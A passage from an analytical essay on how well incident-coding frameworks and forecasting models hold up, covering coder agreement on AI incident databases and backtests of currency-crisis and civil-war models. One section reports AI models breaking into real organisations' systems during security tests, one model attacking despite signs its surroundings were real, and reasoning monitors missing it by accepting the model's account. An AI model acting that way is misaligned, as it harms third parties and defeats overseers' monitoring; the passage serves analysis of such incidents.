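All of these comparisons measured agreement with an expert's considered opinion about an accident or a system, which researchers call concurrent validity. Predictive validity is agreement with later events. To measure it for Net-HARMS, researchers could ask analysts to list the risks at several workplaces, seal the lists, and wait to see which accidents occurred.

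Experts and coders may also make the same mistake. O'Connor's aviators and the two psychologists all knew they were reading about accidents. Knowing about a crash could make a pilot's confidence look like overconfidence to all of them, and this shared bias would raise their agreement. Similarly, a course that teaches people to code every missed warning as "inadequate supervision" would raise their kappa even if supervision had nothing to do with the accidents.

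Low agreement is more informative than high agreement. If coders cannot agree whether a cause was present, a claim that it appears in 18 of 20 disasters means little, because another coder might have found it in 11. High agreement rules out this objection but doesn't show whether the cause made any difference.

Researchers rarely have an independent way to establish the true causes of a real accident, but in a simulator they can plant the cause themselves. For example, they could give a team of AI agents a faulty sensor reading that causes an accident, then hand the logs to analysts who do not know about the fault. They could also include logs from runs with the same faulty reading where something else caused the accident. Analysts who blamed the sensor every time would agree perfectly with one another but be wrong about the second set of logs. This test would work for technical faults, but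 commercial pressure or a culture that suppresses bad news would be much harder to plant.

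## Do coders agree about AI incidents?

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. In each test, a model had to find secret information by breaking into a fictional target. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

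Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RiskNet*, use a taxonomy from MIT that would sort the cause of these incidents by three questions: whether an AI system or a human caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. The answers combine into eight codes. For the Claude incidents, a coder can make a case for either answer to each question:

| Question | One answer | The other answer |
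|---|---|---|
| Who caused it? | AI: the models carried out the attacks | Human: people left the connection open and told the models there was none |
| Was it intentional? | Yes: the models set out to break into a system | No: nobody wanted to harm a real organisation |
| When did it happen? | Before deployment: these were tests that Anthropic runs before release | After deployment: the models were acting on the open internet |

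"After deployment" is hard to defend, and "human" cannot be paired with "intentional" because nobody left the connection open on purpose. A careful coder could still defend three codes, all before deployment: intentional harm by an AI, unintentional harm by an AI, and unintentional harm by a human. If coders split evenly among these, any two of them would agree only a third of the time.

The taxonomy fits the incidents whichever code the coder picks. It would also fit almost any other event, because nearly every harm has a cause that someone can classify as human or AI, and as intentional or unintentional. That is fine for a sorting scheme, but it means the fit is not evidence for any theory of why AI systems cause harm.

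Anthropic itself changed its view of what caused the incidents within weeks. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, describes the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. By September, Anthropic was blaming the models for recklessness and for biased reasoning that led them to discount evidence that the targets were real. It also conceded that in July it had relied too heavily on the models' statements about their beliefs.

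Better evidence explains much of the change. Researchers at Anthropic had restarted the models from points partway through the tests and altered what they saw. One model, Claude Mythos 5, kept attacking when the researchers made the signs that its surroundings were real clearer, and stopped only when the signs were unambiguous. People who code AI incidents from news reports can't run experiments like this. A coder who read only the July account would probably have chosen "human, unintentional", and one who read the September account would have had good reason to choose "AI". But Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet, so "human, unintentional" remains defensible.

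A codebook could resolve the disagreement with a rule. Coders told to name the last thing that went wrong before the harm will choose the AI, while coders told to name the first problem somebody could have fixed will choose the people who set up the tests. Either rule would raise agreement without making the coding more accurate.

### CSET's two annotators

The most careful coding of incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) uses CSET's harm taxonomy. According to the AIID's *CSETv1 Charts*, two CSET annotators classify each incident independently, other people review their work, and a random selection goes through a further quality check. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that the database had CSET classifications for 214 incidents by 2024.

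CSET breaks large judgements into small ones. Before deciding whether harm was to be expected, annotators answer eight simpler questions, such as whether the system could affect physical objects and whether the incident happened during a test. They also decide whether the harm has a clear link to the technology, answering "yes" if the system's behaviour links directly to the harm and the harm might not have occurred if the system had acted differently. For the Claude incidents the answer is plainly yes, and annotators don't have to decide whether the models or the people were more to blame.

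Small questions still need clear definitions. In the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, which lists the fields, two of the four questions about tests have definitions that contradict themselves. For a developer's test in operational conditions, for example, the annotator should answer both "yes" and "no" if the conditions were controlled. These look like copying errors, and the annotators may well have worked out what CSET meant. But the wording would matter in cases like the Claude tests, which were supposed to be controlled and turned out not to be.

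Paeth and colleagues found that better definitions, examples and procedures reduced the variation between annotators but did not remove it, partly because annotators differ in cultural and personal experience. Intangible harm and causation were especially hard to judge. Intangible harms, such as unfair treatment, often leave nothing to observe, so an annotator may not know whether harm occurred or merely could have. Causation depends on what would have happened if the AI system had behaved differently, which is sometimes impossible to find out.

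The rate at which the two annotators agreed is not reported. The database seems to keep each annotator's answers separately, so a researcher could calculate it. The calculation would need care, because many fields allow "maybe" or "unclear". Two annotators who both answer "maybe" agree that the reports are poor, but this doesn't show whether they would agree on the cause given better reports.

A second AIID taxonomy, which covers the technical causes of failures, handles uncertainty more usefully. Its annotators mark each cause as "known" or "potential", quote the passage they relied on, and explain their reasoning. When two annotators disagree, a reader can see whether they relied on different passages or understood a category differently. Paeth and colleagues count 188 incidents coded this way.

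### 1,331 incidents involving children

The most informative agreement figures come from *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The team collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed or may have harmed a child, most from the OECD's monitor. After a pilot, two team members independently coded the incidents, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. The team used a random sample of 150 incidents to measure how well the two coders agreed before those discussions.

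Agreement between coders, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure behind it. Both are below the usual standard of 0.80, and Jiao and colleagues treat every finding about failures as provisional. The coders also flagged incidents in which the harm was plausible but unconfirmed, and Cohen's kappa for these flags was only 0.58.

If the 150 incidents had the same mix of failures as the full collection, an alpha of 0.67 means that the coders named the same failure in about 73% of them. The average coder was therefore wrong in at least 14% of the incidents. This is close to the minimum error rate for Ergai's safety professionals, which was 16%, also with an alpha of 0.67.

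Coders agreed least when distinguishing violations of a setting's norms, such as offering an adult chatbot in an app full of teenagers, from violations of rules or regulations, and when distinguishing improper use from malicious use. The first distinction matters more because norm violations (398 incidents) and rule violations (227) together make up 47% of the collection. The ranking of these two failures is therefore doubtful.

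Jiao and colleagues' main conclusion is more reliable. They argue that harm to children usually comes from how people deploy, govern and misuse AI, and less often from defects in the models. They coded only 196 incidents (15%) as technical failures of a model, and moving incidents between norm violations and rule violations does not change that number.

A coding rule could change the count, though, because the coders had to choose one failure for each incident, the one most directly involved in the harm. In one case, an AI system at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The coders recorded a reliability failure. Jiao and colleagues note that the school also had no step for a person to confirm the alarm before the police responded, but the count does not include this.

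Under this rule, inadequate oversight was the primary failure in at most eight of the 1,331 incidents. That count provides almost no support for the belief that weak oversight causes much of the harm from AI. If coders could record every contributing failure, the same incidents might support the belief strongly.

### Perfect agreement on 20 incidents

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) reports perfect agreement, a kappa of 1.00, between two people who sorted failures of AI systems into six classes, such as infrastructure failures and safety and compliance failures. Bajaj labelled 50 incidents, 36 from public records and 14 composites invented to fill out the classes. An engineer at Meta then labelled 20 of the 50 from the class definitions and a description of each incident, without seeing Bajaj's labels.

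Twenty incidents is a small sample, but that is not the main worry. If the two coders' true rate of agreement were 86%, they would agree on all 20 about one time in twenty. Even that rate would give a kappa of about 0.82, which is very good, using the 21% chance agreement that Bajaj calculates.

The more serious doubts are about the engineer's task. Four of the 20 cases were ambiguous, including an error by a Waymo self-driving car that could have fit either of two classes. Both coders put it under evaluation failures because gaps in the evaluation data were "the named cause". In this case, as in Ergai's study, the coder only had to classify a cause that somebody had already identified.

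Bajaj discloses that the engineer also wrote a study of AI failures that the paper cites. This is not improper, but two people who study the same kind of failure may share assumptions that an outsider would not. The result shows that one well-informed colleague can apply the scheme as its author does.

It also doesn't cover the paper's main finding, that 53% of the public incidents were "silent", meaning no alarm went off. Silence was coded in a separate field, and the engineer received only the definitions of the six classes. The 53% therefore depends on one person's coding. Bajaj also built a keyword program that matched the author's labels in 49 of the 50 incidents, but wrote its rules using those same incidents. Bajaj acknowledges that the match shows consistency, not how well the program would classify new incidents.

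### Are harms easier to code than causes?

There are good reasons to expect coders to agree more about harms than about failures. A news report usually says who was hurt and how, while evidence of the cause may be in a company's private records. Jiao and colleagues' results fit this expectation, since alpha was 0.06 higher for harms than for failures. But with 150 incidents, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.64 to 0.82 for harms and 0.58 to 0.76 for failures, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Both coders had also worked on the rest of the collection, and if the team had used all of it, the intervals would have been about a third as wide.

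Mengesha and colleagues, who estimate harm per use, did not code causes, but their figures show that agreement about harm also depends on the question. People read incident records and decided whether each one involved the right subject (for example, US users of chatbots) and the right harmful event (for example, a chatbot encouraging self-harm). An incident counted only if both matched. Three people coded the incidents about self-driving cars and four coded those about chatbots. A language model coded both sets. The average kappas were:

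| Topic and question | Two people | A person and the model |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars: right subject | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Self-driving cars: right harmful event | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Self-driving cars: both match | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Chatbots: right subject | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Chatbots: right harmful event | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Chatbots: both match | 0.68 | 0.81 |

Coders agreed well about the harmful event but much less about whether an incident involved the right subject, although the second question sounds simpler. The subject may have been harder to judge because many records describe general patterns or do not identify the system's user.

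Harms are probably somewhat easier to code than causes when the harms are visible and well reported. Paeth and colleagues give little reason to expect the same for intangible harms. Bajaj's perfect score was for causes, contrary to this pattern, but the descriptions made those causes easy to identify. Only Jiao and colleagues had the same people code both the harms and the causes of the same incidents.

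### Language models as coders

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to classify the AIID's incidents. A model can code thousands of reports in the time a person takes to code a few, and it can recode all of them when a definition changes. It also doesn't tire or drift towards a looser reading of a category over several months. With the same model, prompt and settings, repeated runs will usually give the same answer.

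In the table above, the model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another on whether an incident counted. This is encouraging, but Mengesha and colleagues call it a sanity check. The self-driving car comparison used only three human pairs and three human-model pairs. On chatbots, one person agreed with the model perfectly, possibly because that person had seen its answers. Without that pair, the model's average falls from 0.81 to about 0.75, still above the 0.68 for people. In the self-driving cases, the model was much worse than people at recognising the harmful event, which the combined figure does not show.

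Zhang and colleagues used models on a far larger scale. Their dataset, RiskNet, contains 54,386 incidents that software assembled from news reports in several languages. To create a standard for judging the labels, they had a language model draft codes for 2,285 incidents, covering the MIT causal questions, the level of risk and the subject area. Two experts independently reviewed each draft, and a third settled their disagreements. Zhang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.74 between the two experts but give no separate figures for each field.

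This kappa is hard to interpret because both experts started from the same draft. If two experts each accepted the draft label 86% of the time without thinking, and otherwise picked a label at random in proportion to how common it is, their kappa would be 0.86 × 0.86, or about 0.74, even though neither had exercised any judgement. Zhang and colleagues' experts surely exercised some, but the kappa alone can't show how much of their agreement came from the draft. The team could have found out by asking the experts to code some incidents without a draft.

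The team then trained a model on these labels and used it to code the whole collection. On test incidents, it matched the experts' label for whether a human or an AI was the cause 80% of the time. At that rate, about 10,700 of the 54,386 incidents are labeled differently from how the experts would have labeled them. For whether harm came before or after deployment, the match was 94%, but the model's F1, a score that can reveal poor performance on rare labels, was only 0.34. If nearly all incidents happened after deployment, a model could reach 94% by labeling almost every incident "after deployment".

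Errors like these matter most when they all go in the same direction. Suppose 100 incident reports list an AI system as the cause, but in 30 of them the real cause was a mistake by the people who installed it. Two language models that code the cause as reported will agree on all 100 and be wrong about 30. Adding a third model would not help if it coded the reports in the same way. Human coders can share a mistake too, but models trained on much the same text may be especially likely to. Their training data may also have included published codes for well-known incidents, in which case their agreement with human coders comes partly from memorization.

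The Claude incidents include an example of a shared error. Anthropic tested whether automated monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught the attacks. The monitors missed the attack by Claude Mythos 5 because they accepted its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when researchers showed them the same computer outputs one at a time, without the earlier context. Incident coders, human or machine, might likewise do better if they read the original records before anyone's explanation of them.

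Researchers can still use models well if people check a random sample of all the incidents, including those on which several models agree, by coding it themselves without seeing the models' answers. Researchers can then estimate how often the models are wrong in each category and correct the totals, though they still won't know which unchecked incidents are coded wrongly.

### A sound test of agreement

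A convincing study of a framework would use coders who had no part in writing it. Jiao and colleagues' codebook, for example, has one code for "anxiety / distress", which the team never used, and another for "emotional distress", which the team used 36 times. People who have worked together know which of the two they prefer, but outsiders would have to guess, and their disagreement would reveal that the two codes mean much the same thing. Mengesha and colleagues suggest at least five coders for each topic, since a single pair may happen to think alike.

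The developers would freeze the codebook before the coding starts. If the coders' disagreements expose a bad definition, the developers can rewrite it, as Abercrombie and colleagues did, but they must then test the new wording on new incidents.

Someone other than the framework's developers should choose the incidents, ideally at random from a collection the developers did not use. That person should also compile the files from original reports and records, because a summary by the developers may already name the cause in the framework's terms. Coders should decide for themselves how many incidents a file contains. Anthropic counts four Claude incidents, but these took place over seven test runs, four of which involved attacks on the same organisation. Coders who count differently will produce different totals even if they agree about every cause.

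Coders also need two ways to decline a code, so that readers can tell a gap in the taxonomy from thin reporting. "None of these" would mean that the reports are clear but no category fits, which counts against the taxonomy. "The reports do not say" would mean that the reports give too little evidence to choose a category. Jiao and colleagues could not assign a category of individual harm to 112 of their incidents for this reason. The person choosing the incidents could also include, without telling the coders, some events that the taxonomy should not cover. If the coders find a category for all of these events, the categories are too loose.

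The results should report agreement separately for each field, at the level of detail on which the framework bases its advice. If agreement is similar to what Jiao and colleagues found, about 450 incidents would be enough to estimate alpha to within 0.05. If five people each spent ten minutes on every incident, the coding would take 375 hours. That is a lot for a volunteer group but not for a government that plans to base its reporting rules on the categories.

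Researchers could also use the Claude incidents to test how much coders' agreement depends on the account they read. They could give half of the coders Anthropic's July account and the other half its September account, covering only the three incidents that appear in both. If 80% of the July readers blamed the people who set up the tests and 80% of the September readers blamed the models, two coders with the same account would agree 68% of the time, and two with different accounts would agree only 32% of the time. If every coder read the same account, researchers would find only the 68% figure.

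## Models fitted to past crises and tested on later ones

Coders can agree about every past accident and still be unable to predict where the next one will happen. Currency crises and civil wars keep occurring, so economists and political scientists have been able to test their explanations of past events on new ones. They also write many of these explanations as equations, which are harder to reinterpret afterwards than a phrase like "inadequate oversight". Researchers have tested some of the best-known equations on later events, and most of these equations did much worse than their fit to the past had suggested.

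### Three currency models and the Asian crisis

In July 1997 a currency crisis began in Thailand, and Indonesia, Malaysia and South Korea soon had crises too. Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, asked how much warning an analyst would have had in late 1996. They took three models that other economists had proposed, fitted them to data from before the crisis, and compared the forecasts with what happened. This was an unusually strict backtest because the models had also been designed before 1997.

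Graciela Kaminsky, Saul Lizondo and Carmen Reinhart had designed their model to give early warning. It monitors 15 monthly indicators, such as exports, foreign reserves and share prices, and an indicator gives a signal when it passes a threshold. Each threshold is the one that minimises:

noise-to-signal ratio = share of quiet months with a signal / share of pre-crisis months with a signal

A month counts as pre-crisis if a crisis followed within 24 months. An indicator's noise-to-signal ratio is how often it signals in other months divided by how often it signals in pre-crisis months, which is the inverse of the likelihood ratio. In the data up to April 1995, this ratio was 0.25 for an overvalued currency, so the signal was four times as common before crises as at other times. The model combines the indicators into an estimated probability of crisis, giving more weight to those with lower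 ratios.

Berg and Pattillo tested the combined estimate on 23 countries over the 20 months to December 1996. An alarm triggered whenever the estimate passed 25% would have sounded in 31 of the 122 pre-crisis months and 52 of the 338 quiet months, so 63% of alarms would have been false. A 50% cutoff would have produced only one false alarm but caught just five pre-crisis months. Throughout 1996, the estimated risk was below 17% for Thailand and Indonesia and above 30% for Brazil and the Philippines, which had no crisis by the model's definition.

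These forecasts were still better than guesswork. A crisis followed 37% of the alarms, compared with 24% of the months without an alarm, and the forecasts explained 28% of the variation in countries' rankings by the severity of their 1997 crises. Professional observers did not obviously do better. The rating agency Moody's first warned about any of the Asian crisis countries in February 1997, when it changed its outlook for Thailand to negative.

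The model with the closest fit to past events did far worse. Jeffrey Sachs, Aaron Tornell and Andrés Velasco tried to explain why Mexico's crisis of December 1994 spread to some emerging markets and not others. They argued that investors fled countries with weak banks and overvalued currencies, but only where reserves were low and the economy was too weak to withstand the high interest rates needed to defend the currency. Their equation explained 69% of the differences in crisis severity among 20 countries.

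That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the equation has six variables, and six variables with no connection to the crisis would explain about 32% of the differences among 20 countries on average (6/19). When Berg and Pattillo refitted the equation to 23 countries with revised data, it explained 44%. The refitted equation's forecasts for 1997 explained 1% of the variation in the countries' rankings, and the best of several variants explained 5%. The equation fit poorly even when they refitted it to the 1997 crises.

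In 1998 Tornell published a modified version that appeared to forecast the 1997 crises well using only data from 1994, but he had chosen the modifications after those crises. Berg and Pattillo cite a later test by Matthieu Bussière and Christian Mulder, in which the modified model did poorly on the crises of 1998. So a backtest can look successful even when the model was designed after the event and only its coefficients were estimated from earlier data.

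The third model, by Jeffrey Frankel and Andrew Rose, used annual data from more than 100 developing countries. It also failed to give useful forecasts for 1997. It explained 11% of the variation in rankings, which is not statistically distinguishable from guesswork for the 13 countries with data. Berg and Pattillo tried to improve the model by measuring reserves differently and adding a measure of openness to trade. At the 25% cutoff, the new version caught 38 of 60 past currency crashes instead of 26, with ten more false alarms. However, it explained only 2% of the variation in the 1997 rankings. With so few countries, the drop from 11% to 2% could be chance, but the much better fit to the past clearly did not produce a better forecast.

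Berg and Pattillo end with a dry forecast of their own: "We can be confident that future papers will predict past crises."

### Sixty causes of the 2008 crisis

Ten years after the Asian crisis, economists had proposed many more warning signs. In *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, Rose and Spiegel (2009) collected more than sixty possible causes, including rising house prices, trade imbalances, and how countries regulated their banks. They measured these causes in 2006 or earlier across 107 countries. To measure the severity of the crisis, they combined the 2008 changes in each country's output, share prices, credit rating and exchange rate.

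Rose and Spiegel could not connect most of the commonly cited causes to which countries suffered. This failure is more troubling because they already knew the outcome and could adjust their statistical model to fit it. They add that an early-warning system faces a harder task, because it must also predict when a crisis will occur.

Rose and Spiegel's (2011) update, *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the Crisis*, tried other measures of severity and other groups of countries. It again found few reliable warning signs, though countries that exported more than they imported seemed better protected from slowdowns, and richer countries seemed to suffer more. When researchers test so many possible causes, a few will probably look important by chance, so even a partial success like the trade surplus needs testing on another crisis.

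The result does not rule out the proposed causes, because Rose and Spiegel deliberately left out contagion, the spread of a crisis from one country to another. If reckless mortgage lending in the United States brought down banks elsewhere, a comparison of national conditions could miss that cause. Similarly, if an AI failure spread from one supplier to hundreds of customers, comparing the customers' own safety practices might reveal nothing about the cause.

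### Significant causes of civil war that predict little

Political scientists often judge a proposed cause of war by whether its link to past wars is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a link that strong. Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010) argue in *The perils of policy by p-value* that this is the wrong standard for policy. Researchers had found many significant factors, but these were little help in predicting where war would start. Governments still based advice on them, and Ward and his colleagues warn that this can distort views of what matters most.

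A factor can be statistically significant but nearly useless for prediction. Suppose a researcher has 8,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), half of them in mountainous countries. Wars begin in 80 of the 4,000 mountainous country-years and 40 of the other 4,000. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand times. But somebody who predicted a war in every mountainous country-year would be wrong in 98% of those predictions and would miss a third of the wars.

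The best-known model of this kind, from a 2003 article by James Fearon and David Laitin, estimates the risk of civil war from 11 factors, including income, population, mountains and oil exports. *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future* (Ward, Metternich and colleagues, 2013) carried forward each country's estimated risk for 1999, the last year in the original data, to 2009. With a warning threshold of 10%, the model flagged 15 of 40 new wars and gave 245 false alarms in 1,270 peaceful country-years.

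The test's design explains part of this poor score. For each later year, Ward and colleagues used the chance of a war starting at any point since 1999, not the chance of one starting in that year. A country with a steady yearly risk of 2.1% would therefore trigger the alarm by the fifth year and keep triggering it until a war began. Largely because of this rule, the share of peaceful countries that did not trigger the alarm fell from 99% in 2000 to 63% in 2009.

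A fairer measure is the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen country-year with a new war above one without. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The Fearon and Laitin model scored 0.65 over the decade, with yearly scores between 0.43 and 0.75. Kindel (2016), in *Prediction and cross validation*, tested the same model by repeatedly hiding a random quarter of the original data, fitting the model to the rest, and scoring it on the hidden quarter. The AUC in that test was 0.74. The model's advantage over random guessing was therefore 0.24 when the test cases came from the same period as the fitted data, but 0.15 when they came from later years. The two tests used different lists of wars, which may explain some of the difference.

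Fearon and Laitin were trying to explain what makes civil war more likely, not to forecast wars, and their explanation may be right even though it forecasts poorly. But its poor forecasts mean that a government could not have used their list of causes to tell where to send mediators.

### A simpler model that did well

In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, Goldstone, Bates and colleagues aimed from the start to forecast instability, which they defined as civil wars, sudden losses of democracy, state collapses and genocides. For each of 117 cases, they randomly picked three countries from the same region that had remained stable around the same time. They then compared conditions two years before the instability began to find those that best separated the two groups.

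After trying a large number of variables, they kept four:

- the type of government, with five categories from full autocracy to full democracy;
- infant mortality compared with the world average;
- armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries;
- severe official discrimination against a minority.

The riskiest type of government was a partial democracy split into uncompromising factions. Other things being equal, its odds of instability were more than 30 times those of a full autocracy. The model correctly classified about 82% of both the unstable and the stable cases.

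Goldstone and colleagues then backtested the model by ranking the world's countries by risk for each year from 1995 to 2004, using only information from earlier years. Of the 21 countries that became unstable, the model had placed 18 in the riskiest fifth two years before. It had also placed 233 country-years there that remained stable, so only 7.2% of the flagged country-years were followed by instability. That is still a good result for such rare events, because the rate for the others was 0.3%.

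The test was less strict than it looks. The analyst estimated the weights from earlier data, but Goldstone and colleagues had chosen the variables and categories using data up to 2003, which already contained 17 of the 21 cases. For example, they had set the threshold at four neighbours because that gave the most accurate results. Kindel warns that choosing variables before this kind of test can drastically exaggerate a model's accuracy. In a draft of their article, Ward and colleagues describe a related danger, "second-order over-fitting", in which researchers adjust a model until it does well on one test set.

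Only four of the 21 cases were new to Goldstone and colleagues, and the model flagged three of them. Three out of four is encouraging, but it is compatible with a true success rate between about 19% and 99%.

Later events provided a better test of the model. In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) found that its accuracy varied substantially over time, peaked in the years of the original backtest, and was relatively poor in the more recent period. The Arab uprisings explain only part of the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues found similar problems with a model of nonviolent uprisings and a model of armed conflict, and concluded that the causes of instability change over time.

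Using later data in the design probably helped the model in 1995–2004, but this cannot fully explain the peak. Goldstone and colleagues had used data from 1955 onwards, so all the earlier decades had the same advantage. The years 1995–2004 were probably also unusually easy for this model to forecast.

### Which models kept working?

The table below compares the three models with counts of hits and false alarms. Each likelihood ratio is the share of real cases flagged divided by the share of quiet cases flagged.

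| Model and test period | Real cases flagged | Quiet cases flagged | Alarms that were right | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaminsky and others, currency crises, 1995–96 | 31 of 122 (25%) | 52 of 338 (15%) | 37% | 1.7 |
| Fearon and Laitin, civil wars, 2000–09 | 15 of 40 (38%) | 245 of 1,270 (19%) | 6% | 1.9 |
| Goldstone and colleagues, instability, 1995–2004 | 18 of 21 (86%) | 233 of 1,225 (19%) | 7% | 4.5 |

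The currency model's alarms were right more often than the other models' alarms, but they were the least informative. Crises were so common in its test that raising an alarm every month would have been right 27% of the time.

No standard correction can be applied to a retrospective fit, because models lose different amounts of performance when tested on later events. The equation built on Mexico's crisis lost nearly all its explanatory power, the civil war model lost perhaps a third of its advantage over guessing, and the instability model lost nothing in its first test but declined later.

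These models differed in how many past events they were fitted to. Goldstone and colleagues used 117 cases of instability to estimate seven coefficients for their four variables, or about 17 cases per coefficient. Frankel and Rose had 60 crashes for 16 variables, or fewer than four per variable. The equation for Mexico's crisis had seven coefficients estimated from 20 countries. Kaminsky and colleagues had about 70 crises for most of their indicators and assessed each indicator separately. Berg and Pattillo conclude that carefully fitting a small set of crises is not a promising way to predict the next ones.

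The researchers' aim also seems to matter. The models that Kaminsky and Goldstone worked on were designed to forecast. Goldstone and colleagues dropped statistically significant variables that did not make their model more accurate. They also compared their four variables with Fearon and Laitin's on the same data. Theirs correctly classified about 82% of cases and Fearon and Laitin's about 71%, although the comparison favours Goldstone's team, which had chosen its variables partly from that data. Fearon and Laitin also relied on some factors that hardly change, such as mountainous terrain, which may help explain why one country has more wars than another but not why a war starts in a particular year.

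Goldstone and colleagues tried neural networks, which can find complicated patterns, but the networks forecast no better than the four-variable model. Simplicity alone is not enough, though, since the four variables came from a long search. Five or so models are also too few to establish which features matter most, especially when the models that did better share several features.

A good forecast does not show that an explanation is right. High infant mortality can help predict civil wars without causing them, because it is a sign of poverty and weak government, which may cause them. Bowlsby and colleagues advise caution in treating forecasts as evidence for or against a causal theory.

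### Companies that stopped being excellent

Like lists of disasters, the bestselling management books *In Search of Excellence* (1982), by Thomas Peters and Robert Waterman, and *Good to Great* (2001), by Jim Collins, chose their cases by outcome. They started with companies that had done well and looked for what those companies had in common. Some of the companies later did very badly. Among the eleven in *Good to Great*, the electronics retailer Circuit City filed for bankruptcy in 2008, and the US government took control of the mortgage company Fannie Mae that year.

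It is tempting to conclude that the books were wrong about what makes a company great. But most of the companies would probably have declined even if the books were right. Outstanding results usually come partly from luck, and luck rarely lasts. This is called regression to the mean. If results in two periods vary by the same amount and have a correlation of r, the best simple forecast is:

expected later result = average + r × (earlier result − average)

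Suppose an author picks companies that beat the market by 20 percentage points a year, and the correlation between companies' relative returns in one period and the next is 0.2. On average, these companies should later beat the market by only 4 points. The other 16 points would disappear whatever the companies' management style, because the author picked companies with high past returns.

To test the explanation, a researcher would need equally successful companies that lacked the praised traits. If both groups' lead fell from 20 points to 4, the traits would not help predict later performance. If companies with the traits kept a lead of 10 points and the others kept 2, the explanation would have passed the test, even though both leads fell sharply. A rater would have to score the traits before the later results were known, and preferably without knowing the earlier ones.

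The same effect applies to models. Berg and Pattillo chose their three models partly because those models had fitted past crises well, so some decline in accuracy was to be expected. If 1995–2004 was an unusually easy decade for the instability model to predict, its accuracy would probably have fallen afterwards even if the causes of instability had stayed the same.

Regression to the mean can also make a useless remedy look effective. Suppose AI companies have an average of 10 incidents a year, one company has 18, and the correlation between companies' incident counts in consecutive years is 0.5. Even if the company changes nothing, it should expect about 14 incidents the next year. If it adopts a risk framework after the bad year, the framework's developers could report a 22% reduction. To tell whether the framework helped, they would need to compare the company with others that had an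 equally bad year but did not adopt it.

### How much of this applies to AI frameworks?

Nobody can calculate a hit rate for most AI risk frameworks, because they do not specify which projects they would flag. An equation with a cutoff specifies which cases it flags, so Berg and Pattillo could count its mistakes. A framework that lists "commercial pressure" and "weak oversight" as causes of harm would need rules for scoring both and a cutoff score for flagging a project. The framework has no failed forecasts only because, without those rules, it has made no forecasts.

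A verbal framework's developers can also reinterpret its terms after each accident without recording the change, whereas anyone could find Tornell's changes by comparing the two equations. It would therefore be optimistic to expect such a framework to perform better on new cases than these models did.

One possible advantage of a verbal framework is that it can include important conditions that are hard to put into numbers. Many analysts blamed the Asian crisis on weak bank supervision, poor corporate governance and corruption, for which the economists had little data. A person inspecting a bank might have noticed these problems. Researchers could test whether inspectors using a framework pick out the right banks in the same way as they test the equations, by collecting the inspectors' judgements in advance and counting the hits and false alarms.

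The shortage of events is a more serious obstacle. Goldstone and colleagues had about half a century of worldwide data, but their ten-year backtest contained only 21 cases. Even 18 successes out of 21 leave the true success rate uncertain, between about 64% and 97%. Minor AI incidents provide larger samples, but a framework that predicts wrongful arrests or chatbot errors may not predict a catastrophe, just as a model of currency crises may not predict wars.

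AI is also changing faster than the conditions in the instability model. Government type and infant mortality usually change slowly, yet the model still became less accurate. A framework based on chatbot failures may become outdated much sooner once companies use AI agents that can spend money and run software.

Finally, people respond to warnings. Berg and Pattillo note that governments tend to watch for the most obvious signs of the previous crisis, so a sign may stop predicting crises once it becomes well known. If an AI company delays a release because a framework flagged it, and no harm follows, the warning will look like a false alarm even if it prevented an accident. Anyone scoring the framework would need to record how the company responded to each warning and count the cases where it changed its plans separately.

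## Forecasting AI incidents and other tests on new cases

Before scoring real forecasts, researchers can run an easier test by comparing the risks people expect with incidents that someone else collected. This prevents a framework's developers from leaving out incidents that do not fit.

### Expected risks and reported harms

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks that AI developers and researchers write about with the harms in the AI Incident Database (AIID). The developers' risks came from model cards, the pages where people describe the models they share on Hugging Face. In July 2024 the site had 461,181 cards, of which 64,116 had a section on risks. Most of these sections were unfilled templates, but the rest mentioned risks 37,401 times, counting repeats. The researchers' risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which lists 967 risks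 from 43 earlier frameworks. Rao and colleagues used a language model to sort the developers' risks and 869 AIID incidents into the repository's seven categories.

Developers wrote mostly about discrimination and toxic content (44% of mentions) and technical failures (37%). These categories accounted for 27% and 24% of the incidents. The other five compare as follows:

| Category | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
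|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups overlook malicious use and misinformation. The gap for malicious use is too large to dismiss among developers. Among researchers it is only five percentage points, and a risk's share of a list is not a forecast of how often it will occur, because a framework usually lists each risk once, however common its author expects it to be. An author who lists fraud and mass unemployment is not predicting equal numbers of each.

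Copying also affects the developers' percentages. 96% of the cards' risk sections were exact duplicates, and Rao and colleagues counted a warning every time it appeared. A warning copied along with a popular model can therefore outweigh hundreds of original ones.

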